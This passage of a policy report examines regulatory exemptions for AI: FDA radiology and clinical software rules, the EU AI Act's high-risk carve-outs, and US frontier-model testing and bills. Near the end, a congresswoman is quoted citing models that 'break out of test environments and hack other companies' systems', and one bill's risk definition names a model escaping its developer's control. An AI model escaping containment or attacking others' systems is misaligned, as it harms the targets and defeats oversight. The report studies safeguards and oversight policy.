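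The two changes also differ in how easily the FDA could undo them. Software that gives one recommendation is still a device, but the agency has chosen to leave it alone, as it did with laboratory tests for 48 years. By the time anyone wants to end that policy, the software's makers will have staff, customers and contracts that depend on it. To undo the change for time-critical software, the FDA would have to convince judges, who no longer have to defer to it, that its present reading of the statute is wrong.

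On the same day, the agency eased its policy on wellness products. It will not focus on products that measure blood pressure, blood glucose or oxygen saturation if they meet certain conditions, according to National Law Review. The next day it withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software, according to JD Supra's *"Deregulation" on the Menu*.

### Health chatbots and the maker's claims

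A maker has a good deal of control over which rules apply to its software, because the exclusions depend on what the software is "intended" to do, and the main evidence of that is the maker's own claims. Similarly, soap becomes a drug when the seller claims it treats a disease.

A health chatbot for the public cannot use the decision-support exclusion, which covers only recommendations to professionals. According to FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency's existing digital health policies still apply to device software meant for patients or caregivers. The chatbot could, however, use the healthy-lifestyle exclusion. A company that sells it as a wellness coach, and tells users that it does not diagnose, has a fair argument that the FDA has no authority over the product. If the company advertised the same program as able to detect heart disease, it would be selling an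 unreviewed device, even though users could type the same symptoms into either version.

This gives companies a reason to keep their claims vague. By June 2026 the FDA did not appear to have authorized any device that uses generative AI, which produces new text or images, according to the Congressional Research Service. In March it had given a "breakthrough" designation to RecovryAI's clinical application for patients, which promises closer attention from reviewers but not permission to sell. A company that openly describes its chatbot as doing clinical work therefore has to wait, while a competitor with a vaguer description can sell now.

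There is a decent case for leaving general chatbots alone. Asking one about a rash is much like consulting a medical encyclopedia, as people have long done, and no agency could check every possible answer in advance. But unlike an encyclopedia, a chatbot can question the user and then offer a conclusion about that person. Generative systems can also invent facts, and their performance can vary between settings. Regulators could address part of the problem under present law by judging a chatbot on how the company promotes it and how it responds to descriptions of symptoms, rather than on its disclaimer. Some people want a new framework that would treat these systems more like health care providers than devices. For a program that answers almost any medical question, that might work better than a clearance for one stated use.

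### The January 2021 proposal

On 15 January 2021, five days before the first Trump administration ended, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) proposed to exempt 83 class II device types and one unclassified type from 510(k) review. Several were AI programs for reading scans. HHS also immediately exempted seven types of medical glove.

HHS explained its method in *Making Permanent Regulatory Flexibilities Provided During the COVID-19 Public Health Emergency*. Early in the pandemic, the FDA had relaxed its rules for many devices that were in short supply or useful for remote care. HHS identified 184 affected device types that would normally need clearance and searched the FDA's adverse-event database for reports about each from November 2010 to November 2020. It found none for 35 types, including a home ventilator, a seizure monitor and software for spotting possible cancers.

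HHS made some reasonable points. It said that preparing a 510(k) submission costs between $100,000 and $4 million, and that established firms may like a barrier that keeps out newcomers. It also found rules that were hard to explain, such as one that exempted a mercury thermometer but not an electronic one that never entered the body.

But HHS chose the devices using only the reports of harm. For 50 of the types it proposed to exempt, it looked only for reports of deaths. One of these types had 73 reports, including 52 of injuries. HHS also treated the pandemic as a test of what happens without review, but the FDA had often excused only limited changes to devices it had already cleared, so the pandemic could show little about new products. Makers new to the device business also had to wait months for the FDA's instructions on how to report harm, according to Hogan Lovells' *HHS proposal to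 exempt medical devices from 510(k) process halted*.

The device maker Baxter and digital health start-ups objected to the plan, according to MedTech Dive, as did radiology societies, according to the radiology news site AuntMinnie. On 16 April 2021, under the Biden administration, HHS and the FDA withdrew it. In the Federal Register notice *Making Permanent Regulatory Flexibilities Provided During the COVID-19 Public Health Emergency* (2021), they said they had found no evidence that HHS had consulted the FDA or even told it about the plan. They also said that the list contained many wrong product codes and included devices that support human life, and that nobody had applied the factors the FDA had used for such exemptions since 1998.

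The withdrawal took three months, whereas the court order on e-cigarettes came three years after the FDA let them stay on sale. The class II exemptions had never taken effect, so no company's product depended on them.

### How little an absence of reports proves

The FDA explained in 2021 that reports alone are not enough to work out how often a device causes harm, because many harms go unreported and the database does not show how often people use the device.

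Suppose that each use of a device harms a patient with probability p, and that a share r of those harms ends up in a report. The chance that any one use leads to a report is then r × p. The chance of no reports at all after N uses is

(1 − rp)^N ≈ e^(−rpN)

The upper limit on p, at 95% confidence, is the rate at which the chance of seeing no reports has fallen to 5%. That happens when rpN is about 3, because e^(−3) is about 0.05. So

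upper limit on p ≈ 3/(rN)

If doctors use a device 100,000 times, 5% of harms are reported and no report arrives, the limit is 3 ÷ (0.05 × 100,000), or 0.0006. That allows 60 harmed patients. The result depends heavily on the reporting rate:

| Share of harms reported | Harms that 100,000 uses with no reports cannot rule out |
|---|---|
| 100% | 3 |
| 5% | 60 |
| 1% | 300 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 |

These figures are upper limits, not estimates, and a perfectly safe device would also have no reports. With no reports, the upper limit on the number of harms is 3/r, where r is the fraction of harms reported, however many people use the device. Wider use lowers the possible rate of harm per patient, but at 5% reporting, 60 people could still have been hurt without a single report. One report raises the 3 in the formula to about 4.7, and the 60 harms to about 95.

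HHS knew neither N nor r for any of its device types. For software that reads scans, r is probably very low. If a program and the radiologist both miss a tumour, the patient may find out a year later, and nobody may think to blame the software. The FDA made a similar point when it said that inaccurate device readings can lead doctors to wrong decisions without anyone filing a report. Lawyers who represent device companies already knew that the agency rarely accepts a low number of reported problems as evidence of safety. FDA Law Blog discussed the argument that a device sold abroad must be safe because it has few adverse events, and called it "not a winning one".

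Hospitals adopted software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms well before anyone had good evidence that it helped patients. Later studies found more false positives and more women called back for further tests, without a clear reduction in deaths, according to the National Center for Health Research's *NCHR Written Comment on Exempting AI and Computer-Assisted Medical Devices* (2026). A large comparison of digital mammograms read with and without the software found no gain in accuracy, and some radiologists detected fewer cancers when they used it. Researchers learned this by comparing thousands of readings, and counting injury reports could not have shown it. The FDA's review of the software before sale did not catch the problem either.

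### Harrison.ai's petition

Harrison.ai sells radiology AI in more than 40 countries and says that half of Australia's radiologists can use its products. In October 2025 it petitioned the FDA to partially exempt four kinds of software from 510(k): programs that detect possible abnormalities, programs that help diagnose them, programs that do both, and triage programs that move urgent scans up the queue. These cover six FDA product codes, all of which were on the 2021 list. Five had no adverse-event reports on that list, and one had a single report.

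The new proposal was much more careful than the old one. According to the FDA's notice in the Federal Register (2025), a company would qualify only if it already held a clearance for similar software. A clearance for triage software would count only towards other triage software, while one for detection or diagnosis would count towards both. The company would also have to monitor its products after sale, disclose information about them and train users. It could sell only to sites with a training programme and users qualified to read scans without the software. It would still have to meet the usual requirements for manufacturing quality and injury reporting.

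The petition's main argument was that American patients get less useful software than patients elsewhere. Carey's *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI* reports that companies often cut their products down for the US market and seek clearance for a few narrow tasks. Harrison.ai's *Closing the AI Innovation Gap* describes software that can look for more than 100 findings on one chest X-ray. It cites a projected shortage of up to 42,000 radiologists in the United States by 2033, and an estimate that AI helps with only about 1% of diagnostic radiology tasks there. If those figures are right, some patients are waiting for a diagnosis that software could speed up. But the US market is not closed, since the FDA cleared at least 255 radiology AI devices in 2025.

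The law also put pressure on the FDA to answer, because the exemption takes effect automatically if the agency does not respond to a petition of this kind within 180 days. The 1938 drug law and the original chemicals law also let a product through if officials did not act in time, but a delay under those laws released only one product, while a delay here would have exempted four kinds of software.

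### What the commenters wanted

The FDA received more than 45 comments, most of them against the petition, though the size of the majority depends on how one counts conditional support. The consultancy Innolitics sorted 20 of the comments in its *Intelligence Brief March 2026* (2026) and found six in favour, eight conditional and six opposed.

RSNA (2026), a society of more than 52,000 radiologists and other imaging professionals, opposed the exemption. It argued that one cleared product is weak evidence about a company's next one, because finding lung nodules involves different patients, images and errors than reading mammograms. Performance can also drop when a program moves to a hospital with different scanners. RSNA warned that failures may go unnoticed, and that doctors would have to trust the developer instead of the evidence.

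The American College of Radiology (2026), which represents more than 40,000 physicians and medical physicists, did not reject the petition outright but set out what the FDA should add if it agreed. The College pointed out that the FDA's published summaries of 510(k) clearances are the main public source on how these products perform, and that exempt products would have no such summaries. It wanted a public information sheet for every exempt product and a rule that makers and hospitals take part in a national registry that tracks performance. The College runs such a registry, so it has an interest in the idea, but a registry did detect the failing metal-on-metal hips. It also worried about who would test the software, because small practices cannot do it themselves and nobody pays them to.

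The National Center for Health Research criticized the test the FDA uses to decide exemptions. The FDA considers whether a device type has a significant history of false claims or inherent risks, whether experts understand what makes it work safely, whether users would notice a harmful change in time, and whether changes would be likely to move the device into another class. The Center argued that too little is reported for anyone to know whether a device has a bad history. This objection applies well beyond AI, since the FDA has used these factors for every class II exemption since 1998.

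### Why the FDA refused

The FDA refused the petition on 1 April 2026, less than three weeks before the exemption would have taken effect by default. Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* summarises the 16-page letter.

The agency did not accept that an earlier clearance proves competence. It had looked back at every 510(k) submission it cleared over several years under one product code for this kind of software. Many of the companies already had a clearance for similar software, yet the agency had put every submission on hold before clearing it. The reasons included problems with the company's performance testing or the results, in every case according to Carey and in most cases according to Harrison.ai.

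Harrison.ai draws the opposite lesson. If every applicant fails at first, including experienced ones, the company thinks the FDA should reconsider the evidence it demands. The holds can't settle this, because they don't show whether the companies fixed bad software or only supplied paperwork the FDA wanted. But they count against the petition, which relied on companies knowing how to test a new product once they had cleared an old one. Under the exemption, these companies would have started selling with the same gaps in their evidence, whether or not the gaps were serious.

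The petition had also claimed that radiologists would readily notice if a change made the software worse. The FDA answered that a doctor often cannot tell whether the software is right about a particular patient. When a program flags a spot on a screening mammogram, it may take a biopsy to find out whether the spot is cancer, so an error would already have caused harm by the time anyone recognised it.

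The agency's other main objection was that each company would have assessed the risk of its own product and decided how much follow-up it needed, and the FDA would have had no way to evaluate those plans. The FDA also argued in its letter that it could not legally grant the exemption, according to Al-Faruque (2026) in *This Week at FDA*. Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* also lists the limits of monitoring after sale as a reason for the denial.

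The refusal fits the FDA's choices that winter. In February it had proposed to exempt electronic stethoscopes only if they contain no algorithm, whereas the 2021 plan would have exempted all of them. The exemptions that Rogers found harmless covered device types the agency had chosen itself after looking at their records.

### Approving changes in advance

The FDA suggested that Harrison.ai could get some of what it wanted through a predetermined change control plan. Device law is built around products that stay much the same after review, and a significant change usually needs a new submission. This suits a hip implant better than an AI program, which its maker may want to retrain every few months.

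A maker can include a change control plan in its original submission, describing the changes it expects to make and how it will test each one. For example, a company might plan to retrain its program on scans from new hospitals and release the new version only if it finds at least as many tumours as the old one without more false alarms. The FDA reviews the plan along with the product, and the company can then make the planned changes without another submission. The agency proposed these plans in 2019, Congress wrote them into law in 2022, and the FDA published final guidance for AI devices in August 2025.

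Such a plan saves much of the time that an exemption would save on updates, but an outsider still checks the product and the test that future versions must pass. It helps less when a company wants to add dozens of new findings, since each needs its own evidence. Harrison.ai says this was its real problem. It wants the FDA to accept tests of the software alone instead of expensive studies that compare how well doctors read scans with and without it. The American College of Radiology suggested something similar for products used only by doctors who can read the scans unaided. This would make review less expensive without ending it, but the mammography studies are a reason for caution because they found problems in how radiologists used the software.

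RSNA supports the plans but points out that they are voluntary and that makers monitor themselves. A hospital may run several AI programs from different companies at once, and no single maker can see how they affect each other. RSNA wants the plans to be compulsory, and it wants radiologists to be able to report poor performance directly to the FDA.

The monitoring that would make lighter review safer is still largely missing. In 2024 GAO recommended that the FDA tell Congress which new legal powers it needs to oversee AI devices. In the autumn of 2025 the FDA collected public comments on how to measure the performance of AI devices in use. Congress then ordered the agency to report, within 90 days of its 2026 budget becoming law, on any new powers it needs to monitor AI devices after sale.

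## Exemptions in the EU AI Act and in US testing of frontier models, 2024 to 2026

Harrison.ai wanted an exemption from a review that American law already required, but for most AI outside medicine, lawmakers are writing the rules and the exemptions at the same time. The EU's AI Act of 2024 places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems and gives companies several ways to avoid them. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that came into force on 27 July 2026, changed some of these provisions and postponed the duties. The United States has no comparable federal law, but its government runs a voluntary programme for testing frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, before release. The programme reportedly exempts open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify.

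### What the EU requires of high-risk systems

An AI system can count as high-risk in two ways, according to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the law. It may serve a purpose the Act lists, in areas such as employment, education, credit scoring, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. Or it may be a product, or the safety component of a product, for which EU safety law already requires an outside assessment. Many medical devices fall in the second group.

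The provider, the company that markets the system under its own name, must do most of the work the Act requires before sale. It must identify the risks of normal use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, reduce them to an acceptable level, and test the system against metrics and thresholds it set in advance. Other duties cover the quality of the training data and monitoring after sale.

Little of this is premarket review in the American sense. For most uses on the list, the provider checks its own compliance, and no official has to approve the system before it goes on sale. For products, an independent organisation designated by a national government checks compliance. A company that gets its hiring software out of the high-risk category therefore mainly avoids duties to test, document and monitor it.

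| Way out | Kind of exemption | What the company must still do |
|---|---|---|
| The provider judges that a listed use is not high-risk | Self-determination | Record its reasons and register the system |
| The AI is part of a machine | Exclusion by legal definition | Follow machinery law |
| The system was on sale before the duties began | Grandfathering | Comply if it changes the design significantly |
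| The system is free and open-source | Exclusion by legal definition | Comply if the system is high-risk, or if the Act's bans or transparency rules cover it |

The Act also exempts systems made exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and those developed only for scientific research. It does not apply to research, testing or development before a system or model reaches the market, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions.

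### Systems that providers judge not to be high-risk

The list of uses is broad enough to catch many tools that do something trivial. Under Article 6(3), a system on the list is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, for instance because it does not materially influence a decision. It must also fit at least one of these descriptions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task.
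- It improves the result of something a person has already done.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and is not meant to replace or influence a person's earlier assessment without proper human review.
- It does preparatory work for an assessment on the list.

A system that profiles people is always high-risk.

Under the EU AI Act, hiring software that puts application letters into a uniform format performs a narrow procedural task, while software that ranks the applicants is plainly high-risk. Software that summarises each application is harder to classify. Its maker can call the summary preparatory work, but a recruiter with 400 applications may read nothing else. The Act's four grounds for exemption all depend on what the system is "intended" to do, as described in the provider's own instructions, sales material and technical documents. Medical decision-support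 software in the United States is exempt from device law on a similar basis.

The provider makes the decision itself, as a food company does with a GRAS ingredient, but it cannot keep the decision secret. Before sale, it must document its assessment and register the system in an EU database, and national authorities can demand to see the assessment.

The European Commission's Omnibus proposal would have dropped the registration duty for providers that exempt themselves. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #34* (2026) reports that negotiators kept the duty but reduced the information companies must submit. Authorities can use the register to see which companies have exempted themselves and ask for their reasons, where otherwise they would have to guess whom to ask. The Commission's proposal had some merit, because registering takes small firms some time and does not itself make software safer.

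The register will not show whether these systems hurt anyone. The duties to monitor a system after sale and to report serious incidents apply only to high-risk systems, so a provider that has judged its system not to be high-risk has neither duty. The Commission must delete any of the four descriptions if there is "concrete and reliable evidence" that doing so is necessary to maintain protection. This is an unusually easy reversal on paper because it needs no new statute, but the evidence would have to come from journalists, researchers, complaints or the authorities' own requests for documents.

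The Commission can also add conditions that exempt more systems, but it needs similar evidence that those systems pose no significant risk, and no change may lower the overall level of protection.

### Machinery and other products

One of the most contentious points in the Omnibus was AI built into machinery. Supporters of an exclusion argued that machinery already had its own safety law, and that a second set of rules would duplicate it and hinder innovation. They largely won, and the Act's high-risk rules no longer apply directly to AI in products covered by the EU's Machinery Regulation. The Commission may instead add health and safety requirements for AI under that regulation.

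This exclusion is milder than the one soap makers obtained in 1938, because another safety law still applies to the whole product. The Machinery Regulation requires an outside assessment of safety components that use machine learning to change their own behaviour. The weakness is that the Commission can add requirements for AI but does not have to. If it never does, machinery with other kinds of AI will have lost the Act's duties on matters such as training data, with nothing to replace them.

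The negotiators were more careful with medical devices and toys, which stay within the Act. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify which of the Act's requirements companies may skip because the product's own safety law gives equal or better protection. The two laws therefore have to be compared before any duty on these products is removed, whereas machinery was exempted without waiting for that comparison.

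The Omnibus also narrowed what counts as a safety component. AI that serves only convenience, efficiency, quality control or similar purposes no longer qualifies, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. In a lift, AI that predicts which floor the car should wait at would probably not be a safety component, but AI that decides when the doors may close would be. A maker cannot avoid this test by understating what its product does, as it might under Article 6(3), because the test depends on what happens when the system fails.

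### Postponed duties and systems already on sale

The high-risk duties for uses on the list were due to begin on 2 August 2026 but will now begin on 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, they will begin on 2 August 2028, a year later than in the 2024 law.

The main argument for the delay was that the technical standards providers were supposed to follow to show compliance would not be ready in time. Each company would have had to work out for itself what the Act's general terms required, and mistakes would have hurt small firms most. But employers and lenders already use software to help them choose between people, and those people must now wait longer for protections that the EU agreed in 2024. Freshfields stresses that the duties themselves have not changed and advises companies to keep preparing.

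A postponement excuses everyone temporarily, so it does not fit neatly into any of the five kinds of exemption. It most resembles the FDA's deferral of its e-cigarette rules, which a judge could end because Congress had imposed the requirement and the agency had suspended it. The same argument would not work against the Omnibus, because the EU's legislators moved the date themselves.

The delay matters more because the Act has a grandfather clause, Article 111. In the 2024 text, the high-risk duties applied to a system already on the market before 2 August 2026 only if its design changed significantly from that date. Systems intended for public authorities had to comply by August 2030, but the clause set no end date for the others. The Commission's Omnibus proposal moved the cut-off to the new start of the duties, so each month of delay would add systems to the exempt group. Under the proposal,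 a company that launched hiring software in November 2027 could keep selling the same design indefinitely without meeting the duties, while a competitor that launched an identical program in January 2028 would have to meet all of them.

There are reasonable arguments for exempting older systems. Employers and banks rely on them, and a provider may no longer be able to reconstruct how it chose its training data. Software also changes more often than asbestos pipe, so many systems will lose their exemption when their providers update them. But the provider is the first to judge whether a change is significant, and it has a reason to split a large change into small ones or put off a safety improvement that would bring the whole system under the Act.

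The Omnibus treats AI-generated content differently. Providers must mark such images, audio, video and text in a form that machines can detect. Systems on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to comply, so their exemption lasted only four months.

### Open-source systems and models

The EU AI Act exempts free and open-source AI systems unless they are high-risk or covered by its bans or transparency rules. The exemption removes few duties, because nearly all the duties that the Act places on systems fall on those three groups. For example, it applies to an open-source program that sorts holiday photographs but not to open-source software that ranks job applicants.

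General-purpose models, which other companies build into their own products, have separate rules. Their providers must normally prepare technical documentation for the authorities and for companies that build on the models. A provider is exempt if it publishes the weights under an open licence, together with information about the model's architecture and use. The reasoning is that anyone can already examine the model.

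The exemption for open models does not cover those that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training has used more than 10^25 computing operations. The most powerful open models therefore have the same duties to assess and reduce risk as closed ones. The Commission can adjust the threshold as the technology changes.

### Voluntary testing in the United States

The American programme began with an executive order of 2 June 2026, which called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order specified that it created no licensing requirement. Every model is legally exempt because no company has to take part.

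The government has nevertheless pressured developers. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October analysis by the legal publication Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), calls this a licensing system in practice.

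In early August the White House went through the framework with staff from large technology companies. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three people familiar with the policy, who said the government would vet the cybersecurity risks of leading products from American developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic but would exempt open-weight models. According to the article, the administration was trying to contain security risks without rules so heavy that the United States would lose the technology race to China.

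The White House had not published the framework when the report appeared, and in early November it was still refusing to release information about it, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Outsiders cannot check how the framework defines an open-weight model, or whether a company could avoid testing by publishing the weights of a model it also sells. They also cannot check whether the exemption would lapse if open models caught up, or whether officials have changed it since August. By contrast, the public knows the terms of the exemption for undisclosed food ingredients.

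The open-weight exemption is made through a definition, but the administration can rewrite the policy containing that definition at any time. In that respect the exemption is closer to enforcement discretion than to the exclusions in the AI Act, which legislators would have to amend.

There is a decent case for exempting open-weight models from testing. They are less capable than the best closed models, and officials have limited time for testing. A voluntary American programme also has little influence over Chinese developers, who make many of the strongest open models, so testing could mainly burden the American companies that compete with them. Researchers and small firms depend on open models because they can run and study them without anyone's permission.

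The argument against exempting open-weight models is that a company cannot recall the copies once it publishes the weights, and users can retrain those copies to remove safeguards. Anthropic, by contrast, could withdraw its models because customers reached them through services it controlled. For two models with equal abilities, testing before release therefore matters more for the open one, since it may be the last chance to stop it.

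Critics have also objected to a voluntary system in general. In a September letter to the Senate's leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and other groups wrote that companies' promises of transparency "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". They asked for binding government standards and mandatory independent audits.

The administration has so far responded with more commitments from AI companies. Under an accord President Trump signed with AI companies on 29 September, six companies agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December and form internal safety teams, according to Reuters's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The six, all American, are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX.

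### How far open-weight models trail

The argument that open models are too weak to need testing depends on how far they trail closed models, and that gap changes. As of December 2026, the best open-weight models are Chinese. They are some months behind the best closed models on the market and further behind the models that leading American companies have built but not released. The strongest open-weight model on one broad index in early December was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

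Kimi's hacking ability is especially relevant because the White House framework is about cybersecurity. Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from the model's training to limit misuse. That lowered its score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, but its predecessor had scored only 33%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). Moonshot did this voluntarily, and a less careful developer could have published the stronger version.

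If open models lag closed ones by some months, testing closed models first gives defenders time to prepare. Suppose the lag is six months, and government testers find in January that a new closed model can break into a common type of server. The testers and the software's makers then have until about July to repair the weakness before an open model can exploit it. But the open model released in July may have other skills that the closed one lacked, and under the reported exemption no official would look for them before release. The EU does not rely on the lag, because its exemption ends once a model passes the systemic-risk threshold.

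### Who falls outside the state laws

The binding American rules for frontier models come from the states, and they exempt companies by size. California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, applies to developers that use more than a set amount of computing power to train a model. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and a transparency report for each model they release. The rest must provide only a high-level report.

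California requires companies to explain whether and how they assess catastrophic risks but does not set standards for what their plans must contain, so even the largest developer can release a model that no official has examined. The committee described the bill as much narrower than its predecessor.

New York's RAISE Act, as amended, also reserves its main duties for developers with more than $500 million in revenue, and Illinois's legislature passed a similar law in 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that a draft federal law adds a revenue test for "frontier developers", a basic category that the three states define by computing power alone. The states' approach is otherwise broadly similar, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* sees an emerging consensus on requiring developers to adopt and publish safety plans.

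These exemptions all depend on thresholds. They leave out developers whose training runs fall below the threshold, however capable the resulting models are, and companies that build products on someone else's model. A well-funded laboratory with little income gets only light duties. Revenue is a sensible guide to who can afford lawyers and auditors but a poor guide to danger, since a model can be just as dangerous when the company that has it does not yet have customers.

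### The FRONTIER Act's thresholds

Congress has moved quickly by its own standards. In June 2026 Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, was circulating a 269-page draft that would have barred states for three years from specifically regulating AI model development. *Congress moves at tech pace* recounts that seven weeks later, Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the draft's section on frontier models as a separate bill.

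The July text of the U.S. House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. It sorts developers by their own and their affiliates' revenue and AI spending over the previous three years.

| Rule | Computing line | Money lines | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Yes | More than $500 million in revenue a year | Published safety plan and a report on each model |
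| FRONTIER, "large" developers | 10^26 operations | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Published safety plan and a yearly outside audit |
| FRONTIER, "very large" developers | 10^26 operations | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | The same, plus assessment by a federally licensed verifier |

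Representative Scott Franklin, a Republican cosponsor, defended the tiers by saying that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way" (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026)). The federal and California thresholds differ, which produces some odd results. A company that earned $400 million a year and had spent $2 billion on AI would be exempt from California's main duties but would count as large under the federal bill. One that earned $600 million a year but had spent only $800 million on AI over three years would be subject to California's main duties but would not count as large under the federal bill. Because the federal bill requires both high revenue and high spending, a laboratory that had spent $20 billion and earned $40 million would not have to produce the safety plan or undergo the audit.

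A more serious flaw is that the bill's review clause would let a new Under Secretary of Commerce raise the thresholds but never lower them. At least every two years, the Under Secretary would have to review the thresholds, decide whether an increase was warranted and publish the reasons. The argument for allowing only increases is that chips get cheaper, so a fixed threshold would eventually cover small firms that the sponsors meant to spare.

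But better methods also let developers reach a given capability with less computing power, which argues for a lower line. If the power required halves every year, a capability that takes C operations today reaches a threshold T after

t = log2(C / T) years

A capability that takes 4 × 10^26 operations now would take exactly 10^26 in two years, and a new model with the same abilities would then no longer count as a frontier model. The bill tells the Under Secretary to set thresholds that cover the models that present catastrophic risk and to account for advances in efficiency. But an official who concluded that dangerous models now fell below the line would have no power to act. The sponsors' summary, *FRONTIER Act section by section* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026), describes the rulemaking authority as narrow.

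The bill's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes many harms. The risk must involve the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It must also arise in a particular way, such as a model helping with a weapon, carrying out an unsupervised cyberattack or escaping its developer's control. Dangerous medical advice given to thousands of people one at a time would not meet this definition, and neither would the harm from trans fat.

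The July bill lists publishing a model's weights as an example of a change that may require a new assessment of catastrophic risk, whereas under the reported White House policy, publishing the weights removes the model from testing.

The outside verifiers would have to show that they were independent of the AI industry, and would disclose their funding. The government would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had approved fell short, unless the verifier had spotted the problem and the developer had ignored it. This is much stricter than the rules for food, where a company may pick the experts who judge its own ingredient. But the verifiers would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, and developers will know the most about the benefits and have an incentive to overstate them.

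### Licensing and government testing

The July bill was meant to produce uniform national rules. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators wanted the power to block unsafe models and to override state AI laws. Overriding state laws can itself create an exemption. If Congress had adopted the July thresholds and overridden California's law, the company with $600 million in revenue and little AI spending would have lost its main duties without gaining equivalent federal ones.

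By December the leading bills had dropped that bargain. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act with two newer proposals, the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act. None of the three would override stronger state laws. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The revised FRONTIER Act still sets no binding federal safety standards, and Obernolte is not formally a sponsor.

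Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December (Targeted News Service). It would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, which makes it the closest of the three to the approval process for new drugs. Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect formalise what the administration already does. Like FRONTIER, it would rely on independent organisations for evaluations.

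The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal use as well as before release. Models would have to meet federal standards. The bill would therefore cover a stage that the EU exempted when it excluded research and testing before a model reaches the market. A rule that began only at release would have missed the incidents that Representative Sara Jacobs, one of the sponsors, cited when announcing the outline, in which models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)).

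The draft would also let the government's AI testing centre, CAISI, limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require a given level of human oversight. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Jacobs describes the proposal as "a floor – not a ceiling", so states could set stricter rules.

The sponsors said the law would adapt as the technology changes, but their announcement did not give a computing or revenue threshold for the frontier models it would cover. That threshold will determine how many companies the evaluators visit, and whether a capable model from a small or unprofitable developer escapes evaluation. Representative Celeste Maloy, the Republican sponsor, said the aim was to make companies show that they have "done their homework" before powerful systems go into wide use. That would put the burden of proof on the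 developer, at least for models above the threshold.

Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE the strongest of the three bills and think its biggest problem is delay. The Commerce Secretary's power to halt a model by emergency order would take effect almost at once, but most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months. Like the supplement bills, all three proposals will lapse in January 2027 unless the outgoing Congress passes them. If the new Congress enacted SAFE in the middle of 2027 with the same delay, government testing would begin around the start of 2029.

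## Why some exemptions lasted, and what that means for writing an AI exemption

The time from the first strong evidence of harm to a lasting reversal ranged from about one year for e-cigarettes to 51 years for asbestos. Where officials ended the exemption for only one product in a category, the table gives that product's dates.

| Case | Exempted | Kind of exemption | First strong evidence of harm | First binding act | Reversal lag | Status in 2026 |
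|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trans fat, as a GRAS ingredient | 1958 | Self-determination | Early 1990s | 2015 ruling | More than 20 years | No longer GRAS; other ingredients still exempt |
| Asbestos | 1976 | Grandfathering | 1960s studies, 1973 verdict | 1989 ban, mostly struck down in 1991 | 51 years, from 1973 to the 2024 ban | Ban on one type of fibre in force |
| Metal-on-metal hips | 1976 | Grandfathering, passed on through 510(k) | 2008 | 2016 rule | 8 years | Premarket approval required; 510(k) survives |
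| Laboratory-developed tests | 1976 | Enforcement discretion | No clear date; officials wanted change by 2010 | 2024 rule, struck down in 2025 | No lasting reversal | Still exempt |
| Ephedra | 1994 | Exclusion by legal definition | 1996 | 2004 ban | 8 years | Banned; other supplements still exempt |
| Bulk compounding of sterile drugs | 1997 | Exclusion by law, with conditions | 2002 | 2013 Act | 11 years | No approval needed, but registered bulk makers must meet federal manufacturing standards |
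| E-cigarettes | 2016 | Enforcement discretion | 2018 | 2019 court order | About 1 year | Review required; enforcement relaxed again in May |
| Low-risk device types | 1996 to 2015 | Agency exemption after a look at each type's record | None found | None | Not applicable | Exempt |
| Medical software under the Cures Act | 2016 | Exclusion by legal definition | None clear yet | None | Not applicable | Exempt, on a looser reading since January |

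### What the dates leave out

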